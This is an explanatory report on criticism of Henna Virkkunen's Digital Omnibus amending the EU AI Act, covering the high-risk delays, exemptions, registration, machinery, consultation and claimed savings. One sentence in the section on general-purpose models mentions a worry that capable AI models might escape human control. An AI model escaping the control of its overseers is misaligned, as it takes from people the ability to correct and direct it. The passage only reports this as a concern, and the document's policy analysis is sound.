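# Criticism of Henna Virkkunen's simplification of the EU AI Act, and her replies

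## What did Virkkunen propose, and what became law?

Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish politician, has been the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy since December 2024. The Commission drafts the EU's laws, and her portfolio covers digital rules, including the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. On 19 November 2025 the Commission, with Virkkunen in the lead, proposed amending the AI Act before its main duties began to apply. The amending law is called the Digital Omnibus on AI, or AI omnibus.

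Digital-rights groups, consumer organisations, trade unions, AI safety advocates and some members of the European Parliament (MEPs) objected. They said the omnibus weakened the law, skipped proper procedure (the Commission did no separate impact assessment, its usual formal study of a proposal's effects) and served large technology companies and the US government. Virkkunen replies that the omnibus makes the law workable without lowering its standards. On the same day, the Commission published a separate companion proposal, the data omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other data and privacy laws.

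### The AI Act and its missing standards

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages up to August 2027. It sorts AI by risk and bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them worse for it. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep records, allow for human oversight and make the systems accurate and secure. Some other systems carry only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's users must know that they are talking to a machine, and AI-generated images must carry a mark that software can detect. Most remaining uses, such as spam filters, face almost no new duties. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have their own rules, which started in August 2025.

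Nearly all of the dispute over timing concerns high-risk systems, which come in two kinds, each with its own annex in the law. Annex III systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as ranking job applicants. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, border control and the courts. Annex I systems are high-risk because of the product they are part of, such as a medical device, a lift or a toy, which must already meet EU safety law. The AI must be a safety component of that product or the product itself, and the product must require an outside safety assessment.

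The Act states the high-risk duties broadly. For instance, it requires a system to be "appropriately" accurate and robust, but doesn't say how to measure accuracy or what score is enough. Harmonised standards are meant to supply these details. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities start by assuming it complies with the duties the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't use them has to defend its own reading of the law, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears. Companies therefore wait for the standards, which were late.

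### June, September, November

Virkkunen first indicated that she was open to a delay at a meeting of EU ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025. Poland, which then chaired the ministers' meetings, promoted a "stop the clock" mechanism to postpone parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, reported that Czechia wanted two more years, Germany was open to an extension, and Spain warned against sliding into deregulation. Virkkunen said that if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...". But she also said at the meeting that the talk of delay had "already created much uncertainty" and that companies had become less willing to engage, according to Andrews in *Support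 for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.

The Commission then sounded much firmer than Virkkunen had. On 4 July it said, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period" (Reuters, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, 2025). At a Commission press briefing that month, a reporter told the spokesperson that Virkkunen had just given Politico a different answer, saying that a decision on stopping the clock would come the following month and would depend on the standards. Kai Zenner, chief of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, had already told Andrews in June that the Commission was "heavily divided".

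On 23 September, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that Virkkunen would like to keep the original timetable, but insisted that standards had to be ready in time for industry to know how to comply. A day earlier, a Commission director, Yvo Volman, had told MEPs that an "overall moratorium" was not being considered, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). His wording left room for a partial moratorium, and Bertuzzi reported that the Commission was considering such a mechanism for November or December.

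On 11 November, at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the next phase of the Act was due in August 2026 but that the standards did not exist yet, though "they need to be ready one year before the next phase". The Commission therefore had to find a way to give industry legal certainty without them, she said. She added that it remained "very committed" to the law's main principles, but would not yet say whether a formal pause was coming, Kroet reported in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*. The Commission proposed the postponement eight days later.

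Virkkunen reversed her position, opposing a delay in September and proposing one in November, though both times she made the timetable depend on the standards. The two statements are harder to reconcile on dates. If standards had to be ready a year before August 2026, they were due in August 2025, which had already passed when she defended the old timetable. By that measure, companies that believed the Commission in July were preparing for a deadline that Virkkunen would soon have to call unworkable.

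### From a moving date to a fixed one

The proposal tied the start of the duties to the availability of harmonised standards or other tools that help companies comply, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The duties for Annex III systems would start six months after the Commission confirmed that such standards or tools were available, and those for Annex I systems twelve months after. Even without that confirmation, the duties would start by 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and by 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

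If the Commission had given its confirmation on 1 March 2027, Annex III duties would have started on 1 September 2027 and Annex I duties on 1 March 2028, both some months before their latest dates. Without a confirmation by early June 2027, Annex III duties would have started on their latest date, even if the Commission had confirmed later.

The design closely follows Virkkunen's argument, since the countdown to the duties would start only once the standards were available. Its weakness is that nobody could have known in advance when the duties would begin. Business groups were split. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the link to the standards, and the telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates instead, Niestadt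 notes. The Council of national governments and the Parliament both chose fixed dates, and the two latest dates in the proposal became the only dates in the law.

| Duties | AI Act of 2024 | Proposal of November 2025 | Final law of July 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, Annex III (hiring, credit, policing and so on) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
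| High-risk, Annex I (AI in regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

The official reasons for delaying the high-risk duties are largely the ones Virkkunen gave. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final omnibus, cites the late arrival of standards and guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the Act. It says both problems put the old start date at risk and would have driven up costs.

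Fixing the dates gave companies a deadline they could plan for, but the public lost the chance of an earlier start if the standards arrived early. The duties will now begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist. The preamble asks the Commission to have the supporting material in place "in due time", but if it is late, postponing the duties would require another change to the law.

The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. High-risk systems already on the market before the start date are exempt from the duties unless their makers later change the design significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The original Act contained the same exemption with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. The new regulation moves the cut-off to the new start date, and one unit sold before then covers later units of the same type and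 model. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale, unchanged, without ever meeting the high-risk rules.

### The votes

The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026. Niestadt dates the Parliament's position to 26 March. The vote was 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Both institutions wanted the fixed dates. They also wanted a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. Public anger had grown over such images on social media, including some that users had made with Grok, the AI assistant on Elon Musk's platform X.

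The ban applies from 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaches the ban by marketing a system to generate such material, or by marketing one without reasonable safeguards when it foreseeably and repeatably does so. Fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026).

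Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then met to agree a final text, in talks known as a trilogue. One round failed, but they reached a deal early on 7 May. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right MEP who led the Parliament's work on the proposal with the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, said in the plenary debate on the deal, "We have over-regulated Europe." On 16 June the Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

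Support fell from 89 per cent of those voting in March to 65 per cent in June. Almost all of the lost support went to abstentions rather than votes against. The roll call in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows which political groups the abstainers belonged to.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
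| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists, ECR (right) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The three groups to the right of the European People's Party supplied 135 of the 174 abstentions, complaining that the omnibus did too little. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the ECR, said in the debate that his group would abstain because the text did not go far enough in simplifying the rules or supporting AI development. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations agreed. Renew also agreed, though most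 of its members voted in favour.

The ECR Group wrote in *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators* that it had backed an earlier compromise "with clear reservations". It tabled amendments for the June vote. One, described by Pisonero Hernàndez in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, would have kept research and testing outside the Act until a product reached the market. Parliament never voted on the amendments because the majority for the compromise was large enough. The Patriots' motion to reject the deal failed by 468 votes to 135.

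Opposition from the other direction came mainly from The Left, which cast 31 of the 57 votes against. Pisonero Hernández reported that The Left and the Greens saw no need to reopen the AI Act and argued that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though both welcomed the nudification ban. But 35 Greens, three-quarters of those who took part, voted for the package. Because they had to vote on the ban they wanted and the delay they disliked together, their support is poor evidence that they had come to share Virkkunen's view.

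The vote also split along national lines. Of the 73 French MEPs who took part, 57 abstained and only seven voted in favour. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* notes that the French members of Renew and the French Socialists largely abstained, not only the Patriots.

The Council adopted the law in Luxembourg on 29 June (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force as a matter of urgency on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for Annex III systems.

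## Does the simplification weaken protection?

A company that launches a hiring tool in 2028 will still have to manage the tool's risks, check its training data for bias and make human oversight possible, as the AI Act of 2024 required. The omnibus barely changed these core duties for Annex III systems. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, describes the Commission's original version as confined to timing and procedure. Objections to the content are mostly about which systems will be exempt from the duties and how much outsiders can find out about those systems.

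The fullest set of objections is in *The AI Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026). European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, published the analysis in June with eight other organisations, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, and urged MEPs to reject the deal. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC, 2025) had objected a week before the proposal, in a letter to Virkkunen of 12 November responding to public reports of the plans. It warned that a delay, an end to companies' AI literacy duty and wider exemptions for mid-sized firms would "substantially weaken the consumer protections". In February, BEUC added in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that reopening the Act would undermine the work responsible businesses had already done to comply.

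### The delay, and the systems that escape for good

Some products will benefit from the 16-month delay for much longer than that, because of the exemption for systems already on the market.

A tool that ranks job applicants might first go on sale in October 2027. Under the original dates, the high-risk duties would have been in force for 14 months by then. The maker would have had to show that the tool met those duties before selling it, and employers would have had to tell applicants they were using it.

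Under the new dates, the tool goes on sale two months before the duties start, so the maker can sell it without meeting them. The maker can still sell the same model in 2028 or 2030. The exemption covers "operators", which includes employers as well as makers, so a firm that buys the tool in 2029 is also exempt from its own duties. In the table, the buyers are assumed to be private employers and the design to stay the same.

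| First sale of the hiring tool | Original dates | New dates |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Exempt | Exempt |
| October 2027 | Must comply from the first sale | Exempt |
| January 2028 | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply from the first sale |

EDRi objects that the exemption rewards companies for rushing products out before the deadline. The exemption also discourages them from changing a product's design afterwards, even to make it fairer, because a significant change would end the exemption.

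It is hard to predict how long the exemption will last in practice, because software changes often. The preamble to the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent to a "substantial modification". This is roughly a change that the maker did not plan for in its first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules) and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. But an exempt tool may never have had a conformity assessment, so there may be no plan to compare the change with.

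Data-protection and equality law still apply to the exempt tool. Those laws help an applicant who already suspects discrimination, whereas the AI Act would have required the company to check for bias before anyone applied.

Virkkunen did not create the exemption, but moving the start date did not have to exempt more products permanently. The same omnibus set a date by which AI systems already on the market that generate images or text had to mark their output. Lawmakers could have set a similar deadline for private hiring tools but chose not to.

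### Registering the systems that makers call harmless

Some systems in the Annex III areas are not high-risk. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider, usually the maker, decide that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human to assess. A program that converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify, but one that profiles applicants never can. No authority has to approve the decision before the product goes on sale.

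The original Act's safeguard was public disclosure. The provider had to write down its assessment and register the system in a public EU database. The entry named the provider and the system, described the system's purpose and status, and listed the EU countries where it was available. It also stated which Article 6(3) condition the provider relied on and briefly summarized the provider's reasons.

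The Commission proposed to abolish this entry. Providers would have kept their written assessment and shown it to authorities on request, but EDRi points out that the authorities would not necessarily have known which providers had exempted themselves. This objection is strong, because authorities are unlikely to request an assessment they don't know exists.

The Parliament and the Council both restored the entry in a shorter form. Before the final negotiations, about 40 organisations welcomed this in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* but complained that the shorter version left out "readily available information". The final law deletes the summary of reasons and the list of countries from the entry.

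The provider must still state in the public entry which condition it relies on to exempt itself, so EDRi slightly overstates the change when it says the reasons have been removed. A rejected applicant who looks up the CV program will be able to read that it performs "a narrow procedural task", but not why the provider thinks so or whether the program is on sale in Spain. A national authority can demand the full assessment, but the applicant or a journalist cannot.

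According to the preamble to the European Union's final regulation, the shorter entry cuts costs and strikes a better balance "without undermining the protection". The savings must be small, though, because the provider has to document its assessment anyway and a short summary takes little extra work. The public has lost a modest amount of information for an even smaller saving, but this is still far better than removing the whole entry, as the Commission proposed.

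### Machinery

The Act divides the regulated products of Annex I into two sections. Products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk duties directly. Each sector's own laws apply those duties to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. In their account of the deal, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, lawmakers say this removes an overlap while keeping an equivalent level of health and safety.

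Trade unions disagree. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) sets out the European Trade Union Confederation's position with the example of a forklift truck whose AI is supposed to detect an imminent collision and brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver has to brake instead. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, contains no AI-specific duties equivalent to those of the AI Act, and that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry those duties over.

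The final law partly addresses this by obliging the Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. The new requirements should therefore cover the forklift's missing record. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the duties start for other Annex I products, such as lifts. If the Commission misses that deadline, machinery will have no AI-specific rules until the requirements apply.

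The omission of Article 26 from the list of rules to carry over is harder to dismiss. The list is mostly about what manufacturers must do, while Article 26 contains the duties of those who use a high-risk system, including an employer's duty to inform workers before using one in the workplace. Unless the Commission goes beyond its list, the forklift driver will lose the right to be informed.

EDRi's wider worry is that machinery law was not designed to deal with bias, surveillance or the monitoring of workers. The change is narrower than this suggests, because software that monitors staff, or assigns tasks according to their behaviour, is high-risk under Annex III in its own right. EDRi also fears that manufacturers will describe risky systems as tools for efficiency or convenience, since under the omnibus AI used solely for such purposes is not a safety component. However, the next paragraph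 of the law still counts any system whose failure would endanger health or safety as a safety component, which includes the forklift's brake, whatever its manufacturer calls it.

For the products left in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where sector law already gives equal or better protection, and can then limit the matching AI Act duties. It is not allowed to reduce the overall level of protection, but it has yet to make the decisions that will show whether it complies.

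### The lesser amendments

AI literacy means that staff understand the AI systems they work with. Companies originally had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that staff had a sufficient level of it. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. BEUC feared the requirement would be removed, but it was weakened instead.

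The Act already let makers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The omnibus extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to makers and users of other AI, on conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. EDRi fears that using sensitive data in AI will become normal, particularly in systems that face little other oversight. But checking whether a system treats ethnic groups differently is difficult without knowing who belongs to them.

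Firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million can now use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and they face lower maximum fines. EDRi objects that a company's size is a poor indicator of how dangerous its product is. This is right, though the core high-risk duties still apply to these firms.

A less noticed change affects equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 77, they must now request a company's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, rather than directly. They keep any powers they have under other laws. EDRi expects delays and weaker independence, and it is difficult to see what the change simplifies for these authorities.

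### General-purpose models and severe risks

Some organisations worry less about hiring tools than about the most capable AI models, which might escape human control or help people carry out cyberattacks. Searches found no statement on the omnibus from the Future of Life Institute or The Future Society, two prominent groups in this field.

The omnibus did not change the substantive duties for general-purpose models. Their developers must document the models, give information to companies that build on them, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the omnibus kept that threshold. This disappointed CCIA Europe, the technology trade association, which called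 the threshold "outdated" and wanted the omnibus to raise it (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*).

The delay did not apply to these duties either. The Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's EU AI Act Newsletter. The powers include demanding documents, evaluating models, and restricting or recalling them. In one small change, the Commission can no longer use an implementing act, a kind of secondary law, to give a code of practice for these models general validity across the EU.

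The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, gained power. It already helped supervise systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It now has sole charge of these systems, including when the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

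The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines, as well as daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. If a national authority suspects a breach, the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. This could make enforcement against the largest companies stronger than under 27 separate authorities, but a national authority can't act alone if the AI Office declines. Under the law, the office is to receive "adequate resources", but the EU's budget process determines the amount, so it may have too few staff to use its new powers fully.

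Someone worried mainly about dangerous frontier models therefore has much less reason to object to the omnibus than someone about to apply for a job.

### Virkkunen's defence of the content

Virkkunen responded to the criticism that she was weakening the law in the European Parliament on 25 November 2025, six days after the proposal. She said the changes to the AI Act were about having standards, specifications and guidelines in place before the high-risk rules applied, and were "not about backing down from these rules". The Partei des Fortschritts, a small German party, reproduces the speech on its website.

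The argument works best for the delay. A company that must prove its system is accurate enough has good reason to want to know how authorities will measure accuracy. But Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, notes that the Act could legally apply without the standards. It does legally need national enforcement bodies, which many governments had been late in setting up. Hanane Taidi, who heads the TIC Council, an association of testing and certification companies, made a similar point to Armangau. She said that until national authorities are in place, the bodies that assess AI systems cannot receive official status and "the system cannot fully function". The lack of national authorities is a better argument for the delay than the one Virkkunen stressed, though it puts more of the blame on the member states.

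Neither argument justifies the permanent exemption for the October 2027 hiring tool. Missing standards are a reason to give its maker more time, but only until the standards exist.

The argument hardly works for registration, because a provider doesn't need a technical standard to state its name, its product's purpose and its reasons for thinking the product harmless. Yet the proposal Virkkunen was defending would have abolished this requirement. The literacy duty had applied since February 2025 without any standards, and the final law's preamble cites the burden on companies, especially smaller ones, as the reason for softening it. Caroli also notes that the Commission could have postponed the high-risk rules through a separate amendment to a single article. That would have been enough if missing support tools had been the only concern.

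Virkkunen gave a second reason in the same speech: cutting bureaucracy, particularly for small and mid-sized firms. That explains the simplified documents and the shorter registration entry. But it is a different defence, because it implies that some duties have become lighter, and the question is then whether those duties protected anyone. The machinery change came out of the later negotiations, so she was not defending it in November. It also fits her argument badly, because it makes manufacturers wait for new rules that the Commission has yet to finish.

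Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, has the opposite complaint, that the omnibus changed too little. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", though she welcomes the ban on nudification apps. She thinks the Act's main faults are in its design. The same standards are meant to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, and too few bodies are qualified to assess products under several laws at once. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision, offer companies little in return for the scrutiny. The standards that companies are waiting for may still not be ready by the new deadline.

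Raposo and EDRi disagree about whether the Act requires too much of companies, but both think postponing it does little for legal certainty. Raposo adds that complicated, uncertain rules favour companies with "enough lawyers, money and time", so a simpler law might protect people better. That is a good argument for redesigning the Act, which the omnibus mostly did not do. "Cosmetic" fairly describes what the omnibus did to the core Annex III duties, but not the machinery change or the delay, which lets some hiring tools avoid those duties for as long as they stay on sale unchanged.

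## Was the law reopened without proper evidence and consultation?

The Commission proposed changing the high-risk rules before anyone had to follow them. It had no record of how they worked in practice, so all its figures for their cost were forecasts. Critics say that it also skipped the impact assessment that might have tested those forecasts, and that it consulted mostly companies about what to change.

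### The missing impact assessment

The Commission's Better Regulation rules, a set of guidelines and a more detailed "toolbox", provide for broad consultation and an impact assessment before the Commission proposes legislation. An impact assessment compares several ways of solving a problem, including doing nothing, and estimates who would gain and lose from each. The rules allow exceptions in urgent cases but don't define urgency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026). When it uses an exception, the Commission must publish a document setting out its evidence within three months of the proposal.

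For the two digital omnibuses, that document was the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), dated the same day as the proposals. The Commission argued that a full assessment was unnecessary because the changes were technical and "not prone to multiple policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), an analysis by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, quotes this reason and rejects it.

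The Commission also received policy options in its own consultation that it could have compared. Some businesses wanted a year without penalties, others wanted to postpone the rules by six to 24 months, and others wanted different dates for different sectors.

The Commission's working document acknowledges that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, so the Jacques Delors Centre slightly overstates its case when it writes that the Commission considered no potential negative impacts. The document calls the delay proportionate because applying the rules on time might be unworkable or extremely costly and would restrict the freedom to conduct a business. But it gives the issue only one paragraph and does not estimate how many people would go unprotected. It also treats the loss as temporary, although a hiring tool first sold before the new date can escape the duties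 permanently.

A missing impact assessment does not make a law invalid. The Jacques Delors Centre explains that the Court of Justice requires only that lawmakers have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The Centre thinks both omnibuses are open to challenge on this ground, but it worries most about the data omnibus, which would narrow the legal definition of personal data.

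Virkkunen gave Parliament a different reason for moving fast. In speeches reproduced by the Partei des Fortschritts, she called the package a "first set of urgent measures" on 25 November 2025 and pointed to Europe's innovation gap. National leaders had also called for urgent simplification in October. The strongest argument for speed was the August 2026 deadline, because a postponement agreed after that date would have come too late. The changes to registration and AI literacy were less urgent and could have waited for the results of the "digital fitness check", a wide public consultation on the whole digital rulebook that the Commission opened the day it published the omnibus.

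The Commission had another chance to answer in 2026, when it replied to the European Economic and Social Committee, through which employers, trade unions and other civil society groups advise EU lawmakers. In that reply, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission repeated its argument about the standards and added that the delay had to be limited in time so that rules central to trustworthy AI would not be put off indefinitely. It did not mention the impact assessment, but it thanked the committee for supporting the later deadlines, so organised civil society was not united against them.

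### Whom the Commission asked

Virkkunen told Parliament that the proposal was "a result of broad engagement" with large and small businesses, civil society and others. The working document lists what this engagement involved.

Anyone could answer the main call for evidence, which ran for four weeks from 16 September 2025. Of the 512 responses, 63 per cent came from companies and business associations, and 13 per cent from NGOs, trade unions and consumer organisations. An earlier consultation, on a strategy to get more organisations to use AI, had drawn 230 responses, including 14 from NGOs and three from unions, though the proportions in both consultations mostly reflect who chose to reply.

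The European Commission lists 45 organisations that its staff met individually while preparing the package. Five are digital-rights or consumer groups: BEUC, EDRi, Access Now, the Centre for Democracy & Technology and the privacy group noyb. None is a trade union, although the AI Act's high-risk areas include employment. Virkkunen hosted two "implementation dialogues" in 2025, on data and cybersecurity, but none on AI.

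The main dispute is about the "reality checks", focus groups held between 15 September and 6 October 2025 in which participants described the practical difficulties of complying and helped the Commission estimate the costs. The Commission says they included businesses and representatives of civil society. In *AI Omnibus*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (2026) says the Commission "primarily invited the private sector" and left civil society out. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, calls reality checks in general "structurally imbalanced". Some imbalance follows from their purpose, because companies know what compliance costs them. But a focus group on compliance is unlikely to hear about harm to other people, such as someone whom a hiring tool has wrongly rejected.

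The Commission heard the objections to a delay. Its summary of the call for evidence records that a broad majority of businesses, especially large ones, wanted a new timetable for the high-risk rules, while almost all the NGOs that replied opposed slowing down. It also records that many small firms asked for guidance, subsidised assessments and other support, not necessarily for changes to the law. Virkkunen was therefore right that the Commission had engaged with civil society. Her claim that the proposal was a "result" of that engagement is much weaker, at least for the delay, because the Commission chose the course that large businesses wanted and NGOs opposed.

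The Commission published Virkkunen's second annual progress report on 4 November 2026. It covers August 2025 to July 2026, the period from the drafting of the AI omnibus to its adoption. The Commission's announcement, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, describes implementation dialogues as part of its "new working methods" but does not respond to the complaints about consultation. According to the announcement, Virkkunen intends to continue with a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law.

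### The letters, and a forum that did not exist

On 9 July 2025, four months before the proposal, 43 organisations and nine individual experts wrote to Virkkunen and two other commissioners, Stéphane Séjourné and Valdis Dombrovskis. Their letter, the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), asked the commissioners not to delay or reopen the Act. If they did propose changes, it asked for a comprehensive impact assessment and an inclusive public consultation first. The Future Society, one of the AI safety groups that seem to have published nothing on the omnibus itself, signed the letter.

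The signatories also argued that companies were citing late standards as a reason for delay when the companies themselves were mainly responsible for the lateness. The letter shows that civil society groups had long complained of heavy industry influence over the standards, but those complaints are not evidence of who delayed them.

The Commission opened its call for evidence two months later, partly meeting the request for consultation, but it did no impact assessment. EDRi, noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties sent a further letter on 10 November, nine days before the proposal. All three had attended a Commission meeting on the GDPR in July, where civil society groups strongly opposed any amendment to it. The Commission still proposed amending the GDPR in the data omnibus.

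A wider coalition also issued a statement that month, warning in its title that the omnibus would mark a "point of no return". In a 2026 open letter, Amnesty International wrote that "over 133" organisations and experts had urged the Commission not to reopen the Act, citing the coalition's statement and the July letter.

By the time of that 2026 letter, the Commission could no longer meet the critics' demands alone. The 40 organisations that signed it therefore wrote to MEPs and national governments just before the trilogue, asking them to reject the omnibus "on grounds of procedure and substance". The negotiators instead reached a deal on 7 May, which also removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements. Parliament and the Council are responsible for that change, which the Commission had not proposed and its working document had not assessed.

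The July signatories also asked the Commission to set up the Advisory Forum provided for in Article 67 of the AI Act. The forum's role is to advise the Commission and the national governments' AI Board, and its membership must balance industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia. More than 30 civil society organisations had sent the Commission suggestions for the forum in July 2024.

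Article 67 began to apply on 2 August 2025, a few weeks after the July letter. The advisory forum did not exist when the Commission proposed the omnibus in November, and it still did not exist on 11 May 2026, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Searches found no later announcement of its creation. The Act does not require the Commission to consult the forum before proposing amendments, but it did establish the forum, with balanced membership, to advise on these questions.

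### The Ombudsman's inquiry into earlier proposals

On the day Virkkunen defended the package in Parliament, the EU's Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, published her findings on three earlier proposals that the Commission had rushed. These were the first omnibus, on companies' sustainability duties, and proposals on farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Commission had considered each proposal urgent and left out steps such as impact assessments and public consultations (European Ombudsman, 2025).

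Anjinho found that the Commission's procedural failings together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had interpreted urgency so broadly that its leaders could in principle declare anything urgent. It had kept poor records of its decisions to skip the rules and published its evidence late. It had also failed to seek a broad and balanced consultation on the sustainability omnibus and the farm proposal. It gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability omnibus.

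The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had objective reasons to act urgently in all three cases. It promised to record and explain future exceptions, and in April it listed the factors it would use to judge urgency. One of them is a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which does little to limit the Commission's discretion.

Anjinho closed the cases on 23 June, a week after Parliament approved the AI omnibus. She called the reply constructive but too general, and warned that urgent procedures could become the usual way of making EU law (European Ombudsman, *Urgent decision-making procedures need further monitoring, says Ombudswoman*, 2026). Her findings are not binding, and she can only monitor what the Commission does next.

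The Ombudsman's inquiry did not cover the digital omnibuses, so its finding of maladministration does not apply to Virkkunen's proposal. The Commission also prepared that proposal better in some respects than the ones the Ombudsman examined, giving the public four weeks to comment beforehand and publishing its evidence at once. It justified the missing impact assessment mainly by calling the changes technical, so the criticism that its idea of urgency was vague applies only indirectly.

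The finding on balanced consultation is more relevant to the digital omnibuses, for which the main public consultation was a call for evidence. The Commission now intends to make such calls its main way of consulting people on urgent proposals, but the European Ombudsman doubts that they will involve people enough.

### The €5 billion

Virkkunen told Parliament that the digital omnibus would cut businesses' administrative costs "by at least EUR 5 billion by 2029". Six days earlier, the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) had given the figure as "up to" €5 billion. The working document uses "at least" in the introduction and "up to" in the table that totals the savings.

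The total savings should be stated as "up to" because the table uses the highest figure wherever the Commission gives a range. Using the lowest figures would reduce the total to about €4.6 billion. The total includes the one-off savings and three years of annual savings, from 2027 to 2029. It covers both omnibuses, and only about a quarter comes from the one on AI.

| Measure | Highest estimate by 2029 | Share of total |
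|---|---|---|
| Fewer cookie banners (data omnibus) | €2,460 million | 49% |
| Lighter rules for custom-made cloud and data services (data omnibus) | €1,016 million | 20% |
| Other data and cybersecurity measures (data omnibus) | €287 million | 6% |
| Removing the AI literacy duty (AI omnibus) | €668 million | 13% |
| Delaying the high-risk rules (AI omnibus) | €612 million | 12% |
| Other AI measures (AI omnibus) | €8 million | 0.2% |

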